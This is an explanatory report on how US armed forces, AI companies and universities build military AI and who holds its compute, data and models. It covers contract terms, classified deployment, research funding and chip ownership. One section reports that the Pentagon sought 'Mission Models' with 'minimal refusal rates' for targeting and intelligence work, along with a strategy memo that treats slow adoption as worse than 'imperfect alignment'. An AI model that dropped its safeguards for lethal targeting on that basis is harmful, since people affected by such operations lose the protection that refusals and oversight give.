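# How armed forces, companies and universities build military AI, and who controls its computing power and data

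## What military AI is made from, and why the state no longer makes it alone

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, translating intercepted speech or proposing targets. From the 1960s through the 1990s, the US defence department paid for most of the American research behind this software. Now a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable systems for ordinary customers and also supply governments. An armed force that wants the best AI therefore has to get it from somebody else, on terms that depend on who holds the computers, the data and the finished models.

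### Compute, data and models

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. A computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes many thousands of chips and weeks or months.

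People in the field call this processing power "compute", and most of it is in specialised AI chips in data centres. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model with a smaller, chosen set of data, such as an air force's maintenance records or a navy's sonar recordings. This needs much less compute than training from scratch, so a ministry that has no hope of training a frontier model can still fine-tune one.

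Inference is running a finished model to get answers. Each answer costs little, but the spending continues for as long as the model is in use. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants to give AI models to its three million civilian and military staff (Department of War, 2026), and every question they ask uses computer chips. Agents, models that work through long tasks step by step on their own, use far more computing power.

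Compute is easier to replace than data but harder to share. An hour on one chip is about as good as an hour on another of the same type, so a government short of compute can rent more. But a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. Data can be copied for almost nothing, but it has few substitutes. A million extra web pages will not teach a model what a particular submarine sounds like, so a company that needs secret sonar recordings has to wait for permission to use them.

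A developer also decides whether to publish the finished weights. Most American frontier companies keep theirs private and run the models for customers in data centres they own or rent. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without asking the developer, including on a closed military network.

### Why a model has to go to the secret data

A classified network is a government network for secret data, cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 holds controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 6 holds secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for anything above Level 6.

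An ordinary chatbot user sends questions to the company's data centre. An analyst cannot send a secret satellite image there, because doing so would be a leak. Instead, the company or a contractor installs a copy of the model on approved machines inside the classified network, with enough chips to run it, and an official signs an authorisation to operate before anyone uses it. Each new version has to go through the same process, so without constant effort, the people with the most sensitive work end up with older models than the public has.

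The Pentagon started its mass rollout on the unclassified side, which is easier. In December 2025 its central AI office, the CDAO, launched the site GenAI.mil with tools certified for Level 5. Staff could use Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

### Privilege and concentration

Privileged access means access to compute, data or models that others cannot get on the same terms, because of law, secrecy, money or contract. Concentration means a few owners hold most of a resource, regardless of who can use it. Discussions of military AI often conflate the two, though either can easily exist without the other.

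Suppose one company owns 60 of a country's 100 large data centres and the army owns none, but a contract gives the army priority use of ten of the company's sites in a crisis. The country's computing power is concentrated in that company, but the army has privileged access to some of it, which a table of ownership would not show. The company may still have no access to the army's secret data.

Concentrated ownership and privileged access also have different remedies. Splitting the company into six would end the concentration but could leave the army's priority access unchanged. Opening the army's archives to twenty suppliers instead of one would dilute a privilege without changing who owns the chips. The two are linked, though, because when there are few owners, a government needs only a few contracts to get a privileged position, and each owner has more bargaining power.

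American policy relies on both private and government property. The Department of War counts among the country's advantages the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI, and the department's own two decades of combat data, which it says no other military can replicate. The government has also tried to own more AI infrastructure itself. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration asked for $46 billion for this purpose through a special budget procedure. By December 2026 the White House budget director had almost given up on that procedure, as Defense Daily reported in *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

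### When defence agencies paid for the research

The state has never built AI by itself. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 to fund the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped organise it, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Air Force was already paying for some of the best early work, including the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful AI program.

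The scale of military support for AI research changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) opened an office for information processing. The National Research Council found that DARPA provided most US support for AI research from then through the 1990s. The money went mainly to MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified the funding on military grounds because AI seemed key to better command-and-control systems, but for ten or fifteen years researchers could mostly choose their own problems. That freedom narrowed after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, during the Vietnam War. The amendment limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to military functions.

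Companies left the government to fund AI research because there was nothing to sell yet. IBM lost enthusiasm for AI around 1960, and other firms that started AI programmes in that decade cut them back once they saw how distant the products were. In speech recognition, DARPA began a programme in 1971 at $3 million a year. Students who worked on it later founded the company that, in 1997, released the first general-purpose program for dictating continuous speech to a personal computer. Few firms will wait 26 years for a product. According to the National Research Council, federal money still made up roughly 70 percent of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering in the 1990s.

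The state held its old position because it paid for the work, while universities and firms did most of the building. It lost that position when others began to pay more. The figures below are from the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021).

| Research and development (R&D) spending | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world R&D | 69% | 30% |
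| US defence R&D as a share of world R&D | 36% | 3.1% |
| Federal government's share of US R&D | 65% | 21% |
| Business's share of US R&D | 33% | 71% |

US federal spending on R&D more than doubled after inflation over these years, but business R&D grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level, and other countries' spending grew as well. A narrower official definition of R&D from 2017 explains only a little of the fall in the defence figure. The numbers cover every kind of research and stop in 2019, before the largest investments in AI, so they probably understate the shift for AI alone. Once companies could sell AI, they could reinvest their revenue in the next model, and the old argument for public funding (that nobody else would wait for the results) lost much of its force. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne,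 2023) contrasts earlier military technologies, which were developed with federal money to meet national security needs, with AI, which is mostly funded by commercial industry for civilian uses.

### From Project Maven to the contracts of 2025

Relying on companies caused the Pentagon problems early on. It was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so in April 2017 it set up a team, soon known as Project Maven, to have software find objects in the video. Google was one of the suppliers. In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the work, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

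Maven continued with other suppliers after one company left. Its descendant, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is now the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence work, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. But in 2018 many firms could build image recognition, and far fewer can build a frontier model, so Maven's survival does not settle whether a company could stop a military programme today by withdrawing.

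Congress had meanwhile created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States risked falling behind its main competitors without a nationwide effort, and found that the Pentagon was far behind the commercial sector in adopting AI. Late that year the Pentagon merged several offices, including Maven's, into the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), as MeriTalk reported in *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*.

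Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and then interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that the industry on the whole regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but that contract law and slow, rigid purchasing put firms off. His sample included AI firms of all sizes, so the result may not apply to the few frontier companies, where staff protest had been loudest.

Those companies returned to military work within about eighteen months. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. In November Meta opened its open-weight Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic began offering its Claude models to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones. Google dropped its pledge on weapons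 in February 2025, citing global competition over AI and the view that democracies should lead its development. That summer the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on compute, which suggests that they also wanted influence and hoped for larger contracts later.

### New names for old offices

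Recent documents can be harder to read because the department now has two names. Its legal name is still the Department of Defense, but an executive order of 5 September 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), gave it "Department of War" as a secondary title. Committees in both houses of Congress voted in June 2026 to put the new name into law, according to Military Times' *Senate committee backs Department of War name change* (2026), but in late November, as Vincent noted, the change still needed an act of Congress. "The Pentagon" means the same department under either name.

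On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical machines that surpass human minds, and the order does not imply that anyone has built one. The CDAO accordingly became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November, with its programmes and contracts unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

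### The two documents behind current US policy

The first is the AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders. The six-page memorandum aims to create an "AI-first" force, and its tone is urgent. Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means that a model does not do what its users intend.

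Most of the plan depends on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who reports progress monthly. Three are for fighting. Swarm Forge is a contest to find new tactics with AI, Agent Network covers agents for battle management, and Ender's Foundry covers simulation. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and the memorandum describes Project Grant only vaguely, as a way to make deterrence more dynamic. The last two, GenAI.mil and a project for office agents, are for the department's daily work. The rest of the plan consists of orders on compute, data, hiring and purchasing, including new contract terms for AI suppliers.

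Trump signed the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It reaches further than the Pentagon, to the whole "national security enterprise", which takes in the intelligence agencies and any other body with a national security role. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a double aim, to speed up the use of advanced AI and to protect it from foreign theft and manipulation. The text has seven sections built around four "pillars":

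- adoption, or getting frontier models to staff quickly;
- adaptation, or fitting commercial and open-source AI to government work before building anything in-house;
- assurance, or making systems reliable and keeping outsiders from switching them off;
- accountability, which covers civil liberties and the responsibility of commanders.

Most of its orders came with deadlines of 90 or 120 days, which fell in early September and early October 2026.

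NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That seems right about the emphasis, but two of the four pillars are still about restraint. How much they restrain depends on guidance that agencies had to write afterwards, some of it in a classified annex.

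## How armed forces, companies and universities work together

In joint development, armed forces and their suppliers exchange knowledge, data and staff while the product is still taking shape. A practical test is whether the supplier gains more than payment. For example, its engineers may learn which intelligence tasks their model fails at and improve the next version on those tasks. An ordinary purchase needs little contact between buyer and seller. A truck manufacturer doesn't have to know where the army will drive its trucks. Armed forces buy some AI this way too, such as chatbot licences for office staff.

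What each party contributes and receives is a better guide to an agreement than its name, because officials and companies call almost any deal a partnership.

| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Money, real problems, test data, briefings on missions and threats | Models and expertise they cannot produce themselves |
| Companies | Models, engineers, forecasts, sometimes computers | Revenue, knowledge of military work, a say in military plans |
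| Universities | Ideas, published methods, trained graduates | Grants, and sometimes computing power or data |

### The prototype contracts of 2025

The Pentagon's CDAO announced deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, although OpenAI had received its contract in June, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The CDAO said the deals were also meant to help the companies understand national security needs, a less usual aim for what looked like a large software order.

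The details came out in September 2026, after the news site The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for fighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. All four contracts also provide for information sharing well beyond what a sale would require.

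Under this provision the Pentagon could give the companies benchmark datasets, sets of test tasks that usually have known answers. A company with a benchmark drawn from real military work can check whether each new version of its model gets better at that work, while a competitor without one has to guess. Officials could also tell the companies about the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and brief them on missions and threats to influence what they developed and released.

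In return, the companies promised access to their best language models, briefings on how those models performed and where the technology was heading, and comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated crisis.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf thinks the companies' forecasts so far contain little evidence and favour risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The objection is fair, but developers know about unreleased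 models before any outsider can test them, so an independent assessor would still need their cooperation. It makes sense to take developers' warnings seriously and to check any reassuring forecasts independently.

Companies can also send staff to work inside the military. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for its engineers to do so, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The engineers help officials install and use the models, but can also monitor how the military uses them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop" among the company's safeguards, along with running the models only in the cloud and keeping its own safety systems.

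Anthropic had a similar arrangement under its 2025 contract, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who relied on public and private sources and had not seen the contract. Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, and the company built Claude Gov, a special version of its model with its own refusals and monitoring. Even so, a company may learn little about particular operations. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

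The contracts list what the parties could or should exchange, but not how much they did exchange. Spending records suggest a slow start. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows about $2 million committed to OpenAI's agreement by the end of March 2026, nine months into its two-year term. This is 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling, though the database may omit money for classified work.

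### The dispute over refusals

Commercial models refuse some requests. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, will not help a user rank people as targets for drone strikes. Officers who choose targets have little use for a model that refuses such requests, so the military and its supplier have to agree on how often a military version may refuse.

One of the released documents, labelled as version P00003 of OpenAI's contract, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version with the same number, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase about refusal rates. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the first document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon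 draft, and that the department removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, then said that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept, which has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is labeled a draft.

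So even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so it does not rule out an earlier one, and the government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the 27 February version. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means little or no safeguards, but that does not quite follow, because a company can also use separate software to monitor what people do with a model, even if the model itself rarely refuses.

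### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7) for "lawful operational use". The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use, was not among them.

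SpaceX owned the Grok models because it had merged with xAI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia mainly sells chips but also publishes its own language models. Reflection, which former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, had not yet announced a commercial product. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible" and that the department wanted open models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies.

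The announcement was closer to a statement of intent than a report of eight working installations. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The department disclosed no dates or payments. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation to run on the classified networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

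As announced, these deals look more like purchases than the 2025 contracts do. They could still lead to closer cooperation, since OpenAI's own move to classified networks included an amendment on embedded engineers. Demand is also high, with more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff using the unclassified site GenAI.mil in its first five months.

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue". She said that much of the department's work is paperwork, and that staff who can compare several models soon notice differences in the models' accuracy and speed. She added that users also need training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

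### What universities contribute

Universities mostly work with the military through grants. An agency publishes a solicitation describing the research it wants, academics submit proposals, and the agency chooses which to fund. The Pentagon also sponsors university-affiliated research centres, which are long-term laboratories that universities run largely for defence work, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Staff at these centres can hold security clearances and do secret work that would be hard to do on an ordinary campus.

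Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). By default, its researchers must be free to publish the work this money funds. The university allows restricted military research in "semi-autonomous units" outside its academic departments and, by exception, inside them. Under its narrow definition of a weapon, an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher counted as non-weapons research because the university itself put no weapons on it.

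The military mainly gets ideas and people in return. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* that AI students often learn on more advanced tools than the world's best armed forces have, because researchers publish most of their methods and code almost at once. But even leading militaries struggle to turn research projects into working equipment, a gap known as the "valley of death". Graduates are probably easier to transfer than prototypes. Widder and colleagues found that one Pentagon fellowship for university faculty aims to train students "for the defense workforce".

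### The gap in computing power

Academics have far less computing power than companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. The computing power used for notable models has been doubling about every five months, which multiplies it by almost 150 over a three-year grant.

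Academics can still publish good work with few chips. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters. They also found that more compute seems to increase a paper's influence but does not guarantee it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also finds no guarantee, based on papers from leading conferences on language processing. An academic with four GPUs can therefore study small models or find a flaw in a method, but cannot train a frontier model or repeat a frontier company's experiments at full size.

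For that, the academic needs somebody else's computers, and civilian grants have become harder to win. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main civilian funder of US university research, kept its total funding steady in the 2025 fiscal year but made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. The other routes are to work with a company, join one, or take defence money. A company can favour projects that suit its business, and a defence agency wants military relevance. Allen and Taufer worry that academics will study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most. The incentive is clear, but these figures do not measure how many people have changed subject because of it.

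The main public alternative is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers and teachers computing time, data, models and training. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads.

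That money covers operations and coordination, but not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the NSF's call for proposals. The computers have to come from elsewhere, including the programme's private partners, of which the NSF counts more than 25. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were among those that joined at the start, Government Executive reported. An academic who uses the public programme to avoid depending on companies may therefore end up using a company's resources anyway.

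Shared computing systems also tend to serve institutions that already have the most resources. Allen and Taufer found that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users of the NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

### A donated supercomputer in Monterey

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, is a naval command that awards graduate degrees, mostly to mid-career officers. That makes it different from a typical American university, but the exchange with a company is unusually easy to follow there.

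On 22 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to open the US military's first DGX GB300 supercomputer at the Naval Postgraduate School, according to the school's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military*. The machine supports a cooperative research and development agreement that the school and Nvidia announced in December 2024. Under such agreements, US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but not money, to joint research with a company. The school has more than 40 of these agreements with industry.

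Nvidia donated the computer to the school's foundation, which installed it and added money for research projects. Vertiv, DDN and VAST Data contributed cooling, power equipment, storage and expertise. The school contributes the site, the faculty, the military problems and students who have served in operations. It also manages access to the machine, which military commands, government laboratories and companies can use through approved research projects with a defence purpose.

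The computer has 72 GPUs, 18 times as many as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use, and draws about 135 kilowatts at its peak. But more than 1,500 resident students and 600 faculty share it, according to Nvidia, and the school's chief information officer expects to need to manage demand carefully at first. It is also tiny by the standards of frontier AI. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Running at 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, a plausible rate for real work, the computer would need about 22 years to reach that threshold.

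The Naval Postgraduate School's DGX GB300 system is better suited to adapting existing models and training smaller ones. The planned uses listed in the school's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* include fine-tuning language models for naval planning and intelligence, training models on operational data, and making synthetic data where the real data is secret or scarce. Researchers also want to use the system for weather and ocean modelling, cybersecurity and disaster response.

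Nvidia receives no payment for the machine, but it gets close contact with future customers. Officers will learn AI on Nvidia's hardware, and some of them will later help decide what the Navy buys. Faculty have the company's teaching kits, and one of its first two AI technology centres in the United States is on the campus. A civilian professor could also use the machine, but only by joining a project that the school considers useful for defence.

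### Does defence money distort or close research?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, made an early argument that military AI endangers open science. They expect autonomous weapons to become central to national defence, possibly within five to ten years. The methods behind these weapons are mostly civilian, since software that guides a warehouse robot can also help guide an armed vehicle. The paper therefore predicts that governments will come to see AI research itself as a military asset and will steer academic funding towards topics with military uses. They may also restrict publication and travel, as some did with nuclear scientists.

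Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that such restrictions would not stop the weapons from spreading. The code and skills are already all over the world, and the weapons need only modest chips. The onboard computer of the V-BAT, an autonomous drone from the American company Shield AI, performs 100 trillion operations per second. The US export-control threshold at the time was 48 times higher.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a co-author at the US Army War College, gives example scenarios of how military work could restrict open research. A university laboratory could come under classification rules and no longer be able to publish freely, or a defence-funded laboratory could absorb a group of scientists and move them away from open-source work. These scenarios do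 not show how often this happens.

The evidence that defence money steers research is stronger than the evidence that it makes research secret. Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from Pentagon grant solicitations between 2007 and 2023, searched them by computer and read a selection closely. Even calls for basic research, which by the Pentagon's definition has no specific application in mind, repeatedly referred to the battlefield. One fellowship invites "blue sky" proposals but requires them to relate to long-term national security needs. A call for basic research on networks of battlefield devices offers a way to get further funding for applied work.

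Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about how the military will use their results. But although a solicitation shows what an agency hopes for, a researcher may describe an existing interest in military terms and then carry on much as before. Widder and colleagues also say the influence is mutual, because academics' ideas affect what the Pentagon asks for.

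Carnegie Mellon takes a great deal of defence money but still publishes research by default. US visa bans on some Chinese researchers were among the clearest restrictions on openness that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cited in 2024. Those bans came from immigration policy, so a university that turned down every defence grant would still be subject to them.

Defenders of military funding reply that it pays for work nobody else will fund, such as the early speech recognition research that DARPA supported. The NSF now turns down about four proposals in five, so a researcher who refuses a defence grant may well get no grant at all. This reply is convincing for long-range research with no product in sight. It is weaker for applied work such as target recognition, where the purpose of the grant is military. An academic with no other source of funding also finds it harder to turn down a military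 topic, which is part of what the critics worry about.

In their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that defence-funded research with only diffuse military benefits is neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom. They would let universities keep taking military money, but want them to handle it as many already handle industry money, with ethics training, administrative oversight and clear rules about which projects are acceptable. These measures could limit secrecy and weapons work on campus, but a researcher who can get a large computer only through a defence programme would still have a strong reason to choose a defence topic.

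## Privileged access to computing power

The Pentagon has far more money than an academic with four GPUs, but it also does most of its AI work on computers that belong to others. These computers have few owners, who also serve other customers, and most of the machines are not authorized to hold classified information. For a security agency, that restriction is usually the hardest of these problems to solve with money.

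### Who owns the chips

The best public figures on who has AI chips come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from chipmakers' revenue, company filings and analysts' reports. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch counts them in "H100 equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip of its own design, can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, but a chip's actual advantage depends on the task.

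By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of that, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that happened, these figures leave out about two-thirds of the computing power that existed at the end of 2026.

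Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has newer, national figures, reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share is higher here than in the count by owner, partly because the national count assigns chips to the country they are in, whoever owns them, while the count by owner assigns them to companies and leaves out smuggled chips, which may be roughly a third of China's total. Even complete data on where the machines are would not show who uses them, because customers can rent many of them remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

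Governments used to own a much larger share of AI computing capacity. The private share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public machines also grew, by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private ones grew faster, by a factor of 2.7.

### One way to measure concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share. Squaring gives large owners extra weight. The index is 10,000 (100 squared) if one owner holds everything and 100 if a hundred owners hold equal shares.

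The table applies this to the end of 2025. The figures for the five largest owners are Epoch's estimates, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The figure for xAI covers its two Colossus data centres in Memphis.

| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
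| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.75% | 8 |
| Total | 14.8 million | 74% | 1,247 |

The other 26 percent belongs to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and many others. They add almost nothing to the index if each is tiny, and at most 126 points if the largest are as big as Oracle. The index is therefore between 1,250 and 1,370, though the last digits are unreliable because Epoch's estimate for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents.

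Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is above 1,800. By that standard, ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated, about as much as if seven or eight equal companies owned them all. This sounds less concentrated than saying that five companies own 71 percent of the chips, but both descriptions come from the same data.

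The answer also depends on whether the owners are counted as companies or as countries. When they are counted as countries, the United States alone contributes 72 squared, or 5,184. The country number is better for assessing powers that a government has over everything on its territory, such as [export bans](#) or a legal right to be served first. The company number is more useful to a customer comparing offers from different suppliers.

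The HHI also does not account for renting. OpenAI owned almost no chips at the end of 2025 but used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, more than Oracle owned. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic control of the work on those chips without changing the index. Epoch AI has since begun to estimate use separately, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

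Renting can spread computing power among many users or concentrate it again among a few. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI also gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would be using about 80 percent. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how little compute could be left for others to rent, even in a market with many providers.

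### Why secure computing power is scarcer

None of these figures distinguishes chips in ordinary data centres from chips permitted to process classified information. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, "The constraint is not chips but clearance." This constraint has several causes.

American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), rooms or whole buildings that meet government standards for walls, locks, alarms and entry. An official has to accredit the space before secret work starts there. An ordinary data centre may need rebuilding to qualify, even if it has many good chips. The computer system itself needs a separate authorisation to operate.

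The people who run the site, including the technicians who replace broken parts, also need security clearances. A background investigation can take months, and with few exceptions only US citizens qualify. A cloud company with thousands of skilled engineers may therefore have few it can send inside.

Isolation from the internet makes each chip less productive. Engineers cannot log in from elsewhere to fix a fault, and staff have to check new software and carry it to the isolated network. Isolation also prevents an agency from sharing spare chips with outside customers. An agency might need 1,000 chips in a crisis but only 200 on an average day. In a public cloud, other customers could use and pay for the remaining 800. On an isolated network those chips mostly stand idle, so the agency pays about five times as much for each hour of useful work. Several agencies can reduce the idle time by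 sharing one secret site, but they may all want more chips during the same crisis.

Government purchasing adds delay. The Pentagon usually starts planning a budget about two years before it spends the money, and chipmakers release a new generation roughly every year. An agency that specifies a chip when planning begins may receive an outdated one.

### Orders to get more

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 has one paragraph on computing power. In it, the Department of War promises to invest "substantial resources" in access to computing infrastructure, from data centres to "the edge", which means small computers on vehicles, aircraft and bases. It plans to draw on private investment through partnerships, work with other agencies on technical standards for new secure data centres, and use a computing platform that the energy department is building. The unclassified text gives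 no budget, number of chips or completion date for any of this.

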